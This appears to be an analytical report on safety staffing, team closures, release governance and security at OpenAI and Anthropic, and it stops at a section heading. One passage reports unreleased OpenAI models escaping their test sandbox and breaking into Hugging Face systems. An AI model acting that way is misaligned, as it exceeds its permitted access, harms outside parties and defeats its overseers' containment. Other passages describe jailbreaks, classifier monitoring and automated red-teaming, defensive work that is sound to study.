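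**Policy** work at OpenAI dates from its early years, when Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, was policy director. Miles Brundage led research on policy and then advised the company on "AGI readiness", meaning how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI. OpenAI expanded its lobbying later, hiring from platform companies. Chris Lehane, who had run policy at Airbnb, joined in 2024 and went on to lead global affairs.

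**Security** was already Matt Knight's responsibility before ChatGPT was released. Dane Stuckey joined as chief information security officer in October 2024, after holding the same job at the data-analysis company Palantir.

**Safety systems** is the unit that makes released models safer through training, filters and tests before launch. Lilian Weng, a researcher already at OpenAI, built it up after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. The unit had more than 80 scientists, researchers and policy experts when she left in November 2024. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). His work also covered alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, so the unit was never clearly separate from the other technical teams.

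OpenAI created the **Preparedness** team in late 2023 to evaluate severe risks. The team tested models for dangerous capabilities and maintained OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, was a professor at MIT. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had led AI teams at Facebook and worked at LinkedIn. After Candela stepped down in 2025, OpenAI advertised the job that December at $555,000 a year plus shares. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

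**Alignment research** is the oldest of the technical functions and has lost the most people to a rival. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Anthropic. Jan Leike came from DeepMind soon afterwards and led alignment until 2024, then went to Anthropic. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, took over some of Leike's work before he also left for Anthropic. Mia Glaese, who later became head of alignment, had also worked at DeepMind.

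The people OpenAI hired from large technology companies mostly worked on rules, investigations, security and lobbying. Quiñonero Candela is a partial exception because he moved from corporate AI teams to evaluating severe risks. Leike and Glaese came from a Google-owned laboratory, but they were AI researchers there.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed 20 percent of the computing power the company had "secured to date" to this work over four years. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist. Its members came from the existing alignment team and other teams at OpenAI, so its size at launch partly reflected the relabeling of existing staff, as with Microsoft's responsible AI staff.

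The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at very large scale. First, they would train it with help from other AI systems, which would judge work too difficult for people to check. They would then search automatically for bad behavior and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, they would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and test whether their methods caught them. Leike said on episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023) that the goal was to solve the alignment problem by mid-2027. This work needed a lot of chips, so the computing pledge mattered more than it would have for a team that mainly wrote papers.

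*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to the promised amount, according to half a dozen people familiar with it. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

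Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman returned within days, but Sutskever never came back to work. The team had lost the only member with enough standing to win an argument over chips. One source disagreed, saying the team had been short from the start.

In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on or closely with the team estimated that it received 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for work that made money. When Leike complained, Murati reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. This account and Kahn's both describe a shortfall, but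 they may not be fully independent because some of the four may also have spoken to Kahn.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what it had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. At least three readings were possible:

| Reading | Share of the July 2023 total in each of the first three years | Share in the fourth year |
|---|---|---|
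| 20 percent every year | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 20 percent in all, spread evenly | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| 20 percent in all, mostly at the end | 1 to 2 percent | 14 to 17 percent |

The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is also a share of OpenAI's growing computing power, while the pledge was based on the fixed July 2023 amount. For the New Yorker's share to equal 5 percent of that fixed amount, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 5. Growth at the low end is conceivable for a company expanding as fast as OpenAI, so the percentages alone don't rule out the milder readings. OpenAI could also argue that it pledged the chips to the problem rather than to one team, since it said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute.

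But these defenses are weak. If OpenAI had meant to deliver most of the chips in the fourth year, it would have had little reason to call the commitment unrealistic in the first year. Nobody has identified other teams that received the missing capacity for this purpose. Even so, Leike told the New Yorker that the pledge was "a pretty effective retention tool".

Sutskever announced his departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Bloomberg reported that their work would become part of broader research efforts (cited in Goldman, 2024). The team had published one notable result, in December 2023, on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips had held back its more ambitious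 ideas.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that they wanted closer testing of models under development and less theoretical work on models that did not yet exist. This is a respectable position, because researchers learn a great deal from real models, but it doesn't explain the refused requests, since much of the team's plan was also experimental.

### Closing teams and spreading the work

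OpenAI has closed or split at least three more groups since then.

| Group | What it did | When it closed or split | Where the staff went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI smarter than people | May 2024 | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on preparing for AGI | October 2024 | Economists to the chief economist; others unclear |
| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's stated mission | February 2026 | Other teams |
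| Preparedness | Evaluation of severe risks | July 2026 (OpenAI denies disbanding it) | Leaders for each risk, under the head of safety |

The AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage left. According to Fortune (2024), he said the team's economic research would move under Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but did not say what would happen to the other staff.

OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the closure and the transfer of all seven employees to other teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist and resigned in July. The team had little in common with Superalignment beyond the name, since Superalignment did technical research, though Gizmodo describes Mission Alignment as apparently its successor. Closing the team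 probably reduced frontier safety work very little, but it removed a group whose job was to remind colleagues what the company had promised.

OpenAI generally explains these changes by saying that safety belongs throughout the company. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) presents the February closure as part of an effort to integrate safety and mission work across research and product teams. In July, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, a title Weng had held for a few months in 2024. In a memo that WIRED obtained, Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had shrunk. Heidecke announced that he was leaving.

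Chen's reasoning has some force. If a team trains a new model every few weeks, a separate safety department may finish its tests after the researchers have moved on. Microsoft made a similar case for putting responsible AI staff inside its product groups, and Google for moving researchers into DeepMind. OpenAI's arrangement also carries the same risk as theirs. Glaese now answers for both research progress and safety, so disputes between the two over chips or time take place inside her organization.

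The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's subjects to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job, and both accounts say that subject leaders now hold the responsibility. They differ mainly on whether to call this arrangement a team.

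Constantin argues that no single team now has an overall view of the risks, a serious problem if a danger spans several subjects. Weeks before the change, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*, unreleased OpenAI models in a large multi-agent test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The incident involved hacking, independent action and cooperation among agents, so a cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each reasonably regard part of it as the other's responsibility. Jain can combine the leads' work, but she also has to run the rest of safety.

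Besides Heidecke and Achiam, OpenAI has lost Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams who left in July 2026, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year, according to Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). One of Axios's sources described the company's wider executive exits, which included the sales and operations chiefs, as a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. That may be true of some of them, but a safety team that changes its leader every year or two keeps losing people who remember why it adopted a rule.

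### Who can stop a release

By August 2026 the subject leaders reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese, who reported to Chen. Jain had been interim head of safety systems in July, and by August OpenAI was calling her its head of safety. Decisions about severe risks follow a separate route, set out in the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework.

Evaluators first report what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The **Safety Advisory Group**, a committee of senior employees, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to proceed. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. They can reject the group's advice or decide without waiting for it, so that the group can't block a launch by delaying its answer. Some releases have also needed approval from a joint board with Microsoft.

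The board of directors' **Safety and Security Committee** sits above the executives. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, less than two weeks after dissolving Superalignment. Altman was a member until that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair and the committee gained the power to delay a release. Under the framework, the board can also reverse a decision by the leadership. This limits Altman's power to overrule the advisory group, provided that the directors learn of the disagreement in time, which a part-time committee depends on employees to tell it about.

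The Hugging Face incident tested this arrangement. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to several safety experts, the models may have reached a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy required a temporary halt. OpenAI froze or slowed some research afterwards and strengthened its monitoring and sandboxes, so its leaders were willing to give up some speed. But a threshold for stopping works only if someone is responsible for declaring that a model has crossed it, and later that month OpenAI reorganized the people best placed to do so.

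Employees also have to be willing to report bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said the firings would make others afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. A company may have good reasons to dismiss someone who mishandles confidential information, and outsiders can't judge the case from the two sides' statements. Even if the firings were justified, they could spread that fear, which matters more at a company where safety staff work alongside the researchers whose work they may have to criticize.

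OpenAI has started to bring in outside assessors who don't depend on it for promotion. In November it described its first agreements to embed assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers reviews of alignment, safeguards and monitoring in a secure space on its premises, with rules for talking to employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. The assessors could restore some of the independent view that a separate safety team used to provide, but they have no vote on whether a model is released.

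### How many people work on safety

OpenAI publishes no current total for its safety staff. The available numbers describe different groups at different times:

| Date | Group | People |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment, when it closed | About 25 |
| August 2024 | Staff working on long-term AGI risks | About 16, down from about 30 |
| November 2024 | Safety systems | More than 80 |
| 2025 | Technical safety researchers, outside estimate | 15 full-time equivalents |
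| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, when it closed | 7 |

The August 2024 figures are an estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave to Fortune (2024). He had resigned over safety and was a critic of the company, but he knew the people he was counting. His count of 16 staff and the count of 80 in safety systems are three months apart, and choosing one over the other changes the apparent size of OpenAI's safety effort fivefold. Both can be right, because most safety systems staff worked on current products, while Kokotajlo counted those concerned with future, more powerful models.

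The safety unit's share of OpenAI's staff is even less certain. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 4,500 by March 2026, when the Financial Times reported that it planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The count of 80 people in the safety unit dates from 2024, and the unit has presumably grown since, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the 2026 total.

Outsiders can identify some safety staff individually, including named leaders, investigators who sign threat reports and researchers who publish safety work, but counting only these people misses most of the staff. The announcement of Superalignment names two authors and one contributor, followed by "others". David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Counting reports would therefore overstate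 the number of people who write them, and counting only Robinson would omit everyone who ran the tests.

Job advertisements are also a poor measure of how many safety staff OpenAI has. They show which skills it wants and sometimes what it pays, but one advertisement may fill several posts or none, and a team that loses people advertises more than one that keeps them. The 2025 advertisement for a head of preparedness showed that the team's top post was vacant, but anyone counting vacancies would have mistaken it for growth.

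Robinson left in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years, and argued in an essay for The Atlantic that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little time for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, hiring more people would not help unless they also got more time before each launch.

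### Teenagers, self-harm and 800 million users

ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and about 800 million in October 2025. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.2 million people a week. At the same rate, the number in 2023 would have been about 150,000.

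If a trained reviewer had spent five minutes on each of these users, OpenAI would have needed about 310 full-time reviewers in 2023 and 2,500 in 2025, the latter equal to more than half its workforce a few months later. No lab could hire that fast, and many users would not want a stranger to read such a conversation. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the model's own answers and automatic detection, and reserve human review for a small fraction of cases.

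Serving teenagers requires safety work that a research lab never had to do. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. The following month the company introduced parental controls. If its systems detect that a teenager may be in danger, a small team of trained people reviews the case and can alert the parents. OpenAI also has to guess which users are minors so that it can apply stricter settings to them. It sends adults it has mistaken for minors to an outside identity company, Persona, to prove their age.

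OpenAI also competes with other labs for safety experts. Andrea Vallone, who led the research team on how ChatGPT should respond to distressed users, left for Anthropic at the end of 2025. In the last days of October 2026, OpenAI added two posts to its *Safety* page, one on detecting misalignment in frontier models and one on new protections for teenagers.

User growth can therefore reduce the amount of frontier safety work even if no staff leave. For example, if a unit of 80 people, the size of safety systems in 2024, spends a fifth of its time on problems such as self-harm and teenagers' safety and the rest on frontier risks, it does the frontier safety work of 64 full-time staff. If lawsuits and a larger audience raise that fifth to half, the figure falls to 40. OpenAI would then have to hire 48 more people, who would also spend half their time on frontier risks, to get back to 64.

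## Anthropic: safeguards, security and policy built around its scaling policy

Anthropic tried to hire safety staff ahead of need by tying its safety work to what its next models might be able to do, whereas much of OpenAI's safety hiring followed the growth of ChatGPT. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, creates this tie by requiring stronger protections before the company releases more dangerous models.

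Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy set Capability Thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability defined in advance, and attached Required Safeguards to each. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and all Anthropic's models before May 2025 ran under ASL-2. Anthropic had to move up a level if a model reached a threshold or if it could not yet show that the model was far enough below one. Tests take longer to give a clear result as models get close to a threshold, so a company that waited for that result before hiring engineers could finish a model before it had the staff to protect it.

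### From a threshold to a list of jobs

ASL-3 is the clearest case of the policy creating work. A model reaches its weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below this threshold for ASL-2, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that after that launch the company decided to have ASL-3 protections ready for its next top model, whether or not the model needed them. Anthropic switched them on with Claude Opus 4 in May, while its staff were still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold.

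The ASL-3 standard lists criteria that Anthropic must meet, and most of them imply a particular kind of employee or supplier. Anthropic describes the measures without saying which teams are responsible for them, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| Criterion | What Anthropic put in place | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modeling | Consultations with specialists from Deloitte, SecureBio and elsewhere | Biosecurity experts, mostly from outside |
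| Several layers of defense | Classifiers that block answers, plus slower monitors | Machine learning engineers |
| Red teaming | Internal attacks and a bug bounty run with the firm HackerOne | Staff and paid outsiders |
| Rapid repair | Retraining classifiers on newly found attacks | Engineers on call |
| Trusted users | Vetting of organizations that need exemptions | Account reviewers |
| Protection of model weights | More than 100 new security controls | Security engineers |

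The classifiers took the most original work. They are language models that read users' messages to Claude and its replies, and block a narrow range of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic sorted uses of its models into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and a middle group that may be legitimate but could also help someone build a weapon. It then trained the classifiers on synthetic examples it generated of each. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

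The slower monitors read conversations afterwards. They are more accurate because no user is waiting for an answer, but they can't stop a response. Anthropic uses them mainly to find **jailbreaks**, ways of wording requests to get past a model's protections, and to measure how often the classifiers block harmless users. When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model writes many similar examples and Anthropic retrains a classifier on them, within days or weeks depending on the threat. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work reliably across many questions, because someone building a weapon would need help repeatedly over a long time. It paid threat intelligence firms to watch public forums and black markets for such jailbreaks, so its own headcount left out some of this investigative work.

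Biologists and other scientists with a legitimate need can be exempted from some of the blocks. Anthropic first checks that their organization is genuine, has basic security and has followed the rules in the past. It then turns off certain classifiers for that organization, but keeps monitoring its use and can turn them back on. This work is close to account vetting at a payment company or cloud provider, and people from those businesses could do it with little retraining.

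The security controls were mostly ordinary good practice. For example, employees who need access to model weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Amazon already had similar controls across its business when it wrote its own safety framework, so Anthropic was partly catching up. Anthropic regarded only one of the main controls as unusual, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

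The final stage took about three months, from the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to that of Opus 4, but the preparation took much longer. Anthropic described two-person approval for model weights in July 2023, ran an earlier bug bounty in 2024 and published its classifier research in January 2025. A lab starting from nothing would probably need closer to two years.

Anthropic had biological-weapons filters but found that it had left them off for outside contractors. More engineers would not necessarily have prevented this without someone responsible for checking that the filters were on.

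### 5.2 percent in security

Anthropic expected its ASL-3 standard to require 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security. In May 2025 it reported 5.2 percent, counting people in "security and security-adjacent roles". At a company of 1,000 people, that would be two more than the minimum, so a stricter definition of "security-adjacent" could easily have put Anthropic below the range.

Not all of this security work is frontier safety work either. Anthropic says its security program protects customer data, cloud systems and other trade secrets as well as model weights. A standalone lab therefore has the attribution problem too, though it is much smaller than at a corporation that also has to protect warehouses and payment systems. If the 52 people spent two thirds of their time protecting models, that would amount to about 35 full-time equivalents.

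A target of this kind would mean little at Google. DeepMind could have almost no security staff of its own because Google's central security department protects it, while Google as a whole could exceed 5 percent without assigning anyone to protect Gemini's weights.

The target also depends on who the attackers are. ASL-3 covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and broad attacks by governments, but not employees with regular access to the weights or government programs aimed specifically at Anthropic. Defending against a determined intelligence service would probably take far more than 5 percent of a company this size, or require a partner that already does it.

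### The teams and the people who left

Anthropic has at least five functions that do frontier safety work, and their sizes are mostly unknown.

The Safeguards organization runs the classifiers, investigates misuse and bans accounts. Several of its leaders in enforcement came from online platforms. Its research team started in 2025 under Mrinank Sharma, who had joined Anthropic in August 2023 after a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. Sharma was also the lead author of the classifier research that ASL-3 depends on.

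The Frontier Red Team, which Logan Graham led in 2025, tests new models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic uses its results to help decide which protections a model needs. Several teams work on alignment. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, and Samuel Marks leads the Cognitive Oversight team, according to Fortune (2026). The best available figure for all technical safety research staff is still the outside estimate of 40 full-time equivalents in 2025.

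Jason Clinton, who became chief information security officer in 2023, previously worked on security at Google. Cofounder Jack Clark built the policy team. Like the technical teams, it has deadlines. It must deliver a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies by December 15, 2026, and, by January 15, 2027, either a framework for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation for not publishing one.

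Anthropic lost the leader of its classifier research when Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026, a loss that a headcount would show only as one fewer employee. He wrote in a long letter to colleagues that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, in himself and in the organization. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connects this to Anthropic's commercial growth and its work with the US military. But the letter also discussed much broader dangers to the world, and he didn't leave over one identifiable decision. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that his was one of several public departures from OpenAI and Anthropic that month. OpenAI also hired its new head of preparedness from Anthropic that month.

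In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies over the previous three years, resigned and accused them more directly, writing that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two team leaders responded publicly, speaking for themselves rather than the company. Hubinger agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent AI and was not clearly on track to get one, which *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports. Marks posted his own thread saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction.

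Anthropic deserves credit that its senior staff can say such things under their own names, especially as researchers at OpenAI were soon warning that dismissals there would discourage people from raising concerns. But Hubinger's answer also makes the size of the alignment team less reassuring, because if nobody has a plan, forty researchers may be no closer to finding one than twenty would be.

### Choosing between security projects

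When Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy in early 2026, it relied less on thresholds because it had found them "far more ambiguous" than expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most with deadlines. Anthropic hopes the deadlines will get departments with different bosses to work together, as it thinks the ASL-3 requirements did.

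The company also logs each change to the roadmap, usually with a reason, which makes the log a better record of where resources ran short than any staff total.

On May 5, 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from May 15 to September 30. The two moonshots were a prototype of a research environment cut off from outside networks and a way to check that an answer came from a particular set of model weights. Anthropic moved the resources to a goal called "Leveling up across the board", a long list of more ordinary security improvements, because it expected them to have a larger safety benefit.

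This was probably the right choice, because attackers look for the weakest point, and many small repairs can improve security more than one impressive new system. Early discussions had also led Anthropic to doubt that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive.

But the choice shows that Anthropic could not do both at full speed. Money is an unlikely reason. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company held more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic more likely had too few engineers who understood both advanced security and its own systems, and it can't hire such people quickly at any salary. A large corporation may have an advantage because it can borrow experienced security engineers from other products, though they would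 still have to learn how the models are trained and served.

By October 19 most of the goals had changed in some way:

| Goal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Moonshot security research | Postponed in May, broadly achieved by October |
| Leveling up across the board | Expanded in October to cover datacenters and platform security; due July 1, 2027 |
| Better rules for data retention | Internal report finished in March; no new goal set in May |
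| Roadmap for policymakers | Completed in July; two new policy goals added in October |
| World-class internal red-teaming | Completed in October, ahead of its January 1, 2027 deadline |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | Retired in October |
| Automated attack investigations | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Monitoring of all important internal AI development | Due January 1, 2027 |

The result described as "broadly achieved" was a compromise. Anthropic built prototype environments, mainly to learn how much strict isolation would slow its researchers, and left most of the matching physical security for later "in favor of other work". The second moonshot produced a working prototype. While building it, Anthropic also began digitally signing its internal model traffic, and the signatures caught one rare, harmless error.

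Anthropic dropped its goal on data retention but continued the work. It had already begun a major project on retaining data from some future models and thought another public deadline would add nothing. The project also affects customers who use Claude through cloud providers.

The retired goal is harder to judge. It was to make sure that training and testing followed Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's published description of how its models should behave, and the company did much of this. It now scores models against the constitution in its automated alignment tests and reports the results. It also checked a representative sample of its training data and rewards, but stopped routine checks because the first had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. A later rerun found nothing either. Anthropic also tested its arguments that its models are safe on "model organisms", models that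 researchers deliberately give a flaw, but less extensively than it had intended.

Dropping a check that finds nothing is a sensible way to save staff time, provided the check was good enough to find a problem. But alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four main areas without its own dated goal, just weeks after the head of alignment science said the company had no plan for its hardest problem. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which goals would help most. That is a better reason for not having a goal than being too busy, but Anthropic uses deadlines to make departments cooperate, and it has given up that pressure in the area where its own staff are most worried.

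Outsiders see only part of this, because Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version and gives the full one to every full-time employee, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic says the trustees, who are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of its directors. They could in principle object if a safety goal lost its staff, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts they would see this as their job. He thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

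### When software does the red-teaming

The completed red-teaming goal matters most for counting staff. Anthropic had tested its biological-weapons classifiers partly through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. It ran the latest bounties between April 20 and September 11, 2026. It also built an automated red-teaming system and compared the system's results with the best human submissions.

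The comparison paired each of eight questions from the bounties with each of three generations of the classifiers that Anthropic runs in its products, for 24 pairings in total. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic had set a goal of producing more substantial findings overall than the bounties did, and judged that the system met it.

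Anthropic both designed the system and judged its results. The 24 pairings cover only one kind of weapon, and they are not independent trials, since they reuse the same eight questions on related classifiers. Still, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of them, which is too lopsided to be luck, and the gain in speed alone would make it valuable.

Replacing outside bounty hunters with software has almost no effect on Anthropic's safety headcount. The bounty hunters were never counted as staff, and the engineers who built the system may already have been on the safety staff. Anthropic can now do in two days what used to take the bounty hunters weeks or months, but its headcount would not reflect that change.

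Automation can reduce a lab's safety headcount while increasing the amount of testing it does. Suppose a lab has ten red-teamers who each test one classifier a month. If it replaces them with three engineers and a system that tests a classifier in two days, the staff doing this job falls by 70 percent, while testing rises by half to 15 classifiers a month with one copy of the system running. Adding copies would increase testing further and require only more chips.

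A smaller team is not necessarily as good, though. People may notice odd behavior that nobody told the system to look for, and a company that relies on one system can miss whatever that system misses. Faster attacks also create more repair work. If finding a weakness takes two days and repairing it takes weeks, the engineers who retrain the classifiers become the bottleneck. For this kind of work, it would be more useful to know how many weaknesses a company finds, how long each stays open and how much computing power the search uses than to know the size of the team.

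Anthropic also intends to automate misuse investigations, for which labs have hired many people from online platforms. By January 1, 2027, it wants a system that can investigate coordinated attacks with "minimal or no human involvement", beginning with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. If it succeeds, the number of investigators, like the number of red-teamers, will be a poor guide to how much work is done.

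### Safety in the accounts

The detailed accounts Anthropic had to publish when it applied to sell shares in October 2026 do not show how much it spends on safety. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports about $17 billion in operating expenses for the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Safety is not listed separately among these costs. Safety researchers' pay is presumably included in personnel, and the cost of running classifiers in computing.

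Parts of the spending on security and safety can be roughly estimated. If security staff were still 5.2 percent of employees and cost as much as the average colleague, they accounted for about $164 million of personnel expenses in the half-year. If safety's 6 percent share of research computing in July had applied all half-year, and all of the $8.95 billion had gone to research, safety's share would have been about $540 million. Much of the money went to serving customers, so the actual amount was lower. Both estimates are too rough to compare with another company's.

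Press coverage of the filing does not give a staff total, but it contains a clue. Fried reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee as of the end of the third quarter, calculated from the previous twelve months' revenue and the latest annual headcount. For the twelve months to September, that implies between about 5,200 and 5,800 employees. But the financial statements in the October filing ran only to June, and if the calculation stopped there too, it implies between about 2,900 and 3,400. (Both ranges assume that revenue in the last quarter of 2025, which is missing from these reports, fell between the figures for the quarters before and after it.)

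Applying the 5.2 percent security share from 2025 to these totals would give 150 to 300 security staff. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic grew from 85 employees at the start of 2023 to 300 within the year. Its security staff alone may now be about as large as the whole company was that year, when it published its scaling policy.

Anthropic loses revenue every time it closes an account for misuse, so better enforcement would appear in its accounts as slower growth, not as a safety expense. The company disclosed that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion of about $33 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think that much of this came from rivals who query Claude in enormous volumes to train their own models, which is mainly a commercial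 problem.

In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with autonomous AI, and that some of its agreements with outside model evaluators expose it to unlimited liability for certain third-party claims. Few small labs could accept such terms, which suggests that outside testing isn't always a cheap substitute for staff. Mowshowitz still thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to look like a normal company. Investors are less likely than other readers to welcome a promise to outspend rivals on safety, so the filing may understate how much Anthropic would spend.

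Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 added third-quarter results, but the details reported so far include no safety budget. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. The company attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations.

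The amendment also shows the scaling policy creating work again. Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, and on November 10 it announced that it had, based on what it expected from future models. As with ASL-3, the company acted on a forecast before its current models had clearly crossed the threshold. It has less time to prepare this time, because the danger is that AI research will speed up faster than Anthropic can hire and train people to check it.

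## Microsoft and OpenAI: who approves a release

OpenAI builds models and Microsoft puts them into products such as Bing, so a release can need a decision from both companies. From about 2021 they shared part of that decision through a joint committee, the Deployment Safety Board. A partner's reviewers are one way for a standalone lab to make up for a small safety staff without adding to its own headcount. How well this works depends on whether the partner submits models for review, which Microsoft failed to do with an early version of GPT-4 in India.

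### How the joint board worked

In a policy paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that it and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds. A model that met one went to the board before its first release, or before either company deployed it in a product. Staff from both companies prepared a file on how they had identified, measured and reduced risks, in some cases with adversarial testing or outside evaluations. The review also covered the model's capabilities. Microsoft then reviewed the finished product separately, because a product such as a search engine can have filters and limits that the model alone lacks.

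Microsoft's description of the board leaves out the thresholds, who the members were, how many each company chose and what happened when they disagreed. OpenAI evidently needed the board's approval for some changes to GPT-4, since OpenAI's directors later argued about which changes the board had approved. The board seems to have had less control over Microsoft, because OpenAI was developing its frontier models on Microsoft's computers and Microsoft mentions no technical lock or penalty that would have kept it from using one too early.

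The board's starting date is a little unclear. Microsoft wrote that the companies set up the board's "processes" in 2021 and had used them on GPT-4, but a spokesperson later said "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved GPT-4. The simplest explanation is that one review process changed its name or form. On either account, the companies had a joint review in place by the time of the India test.

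### GPT-4 in India

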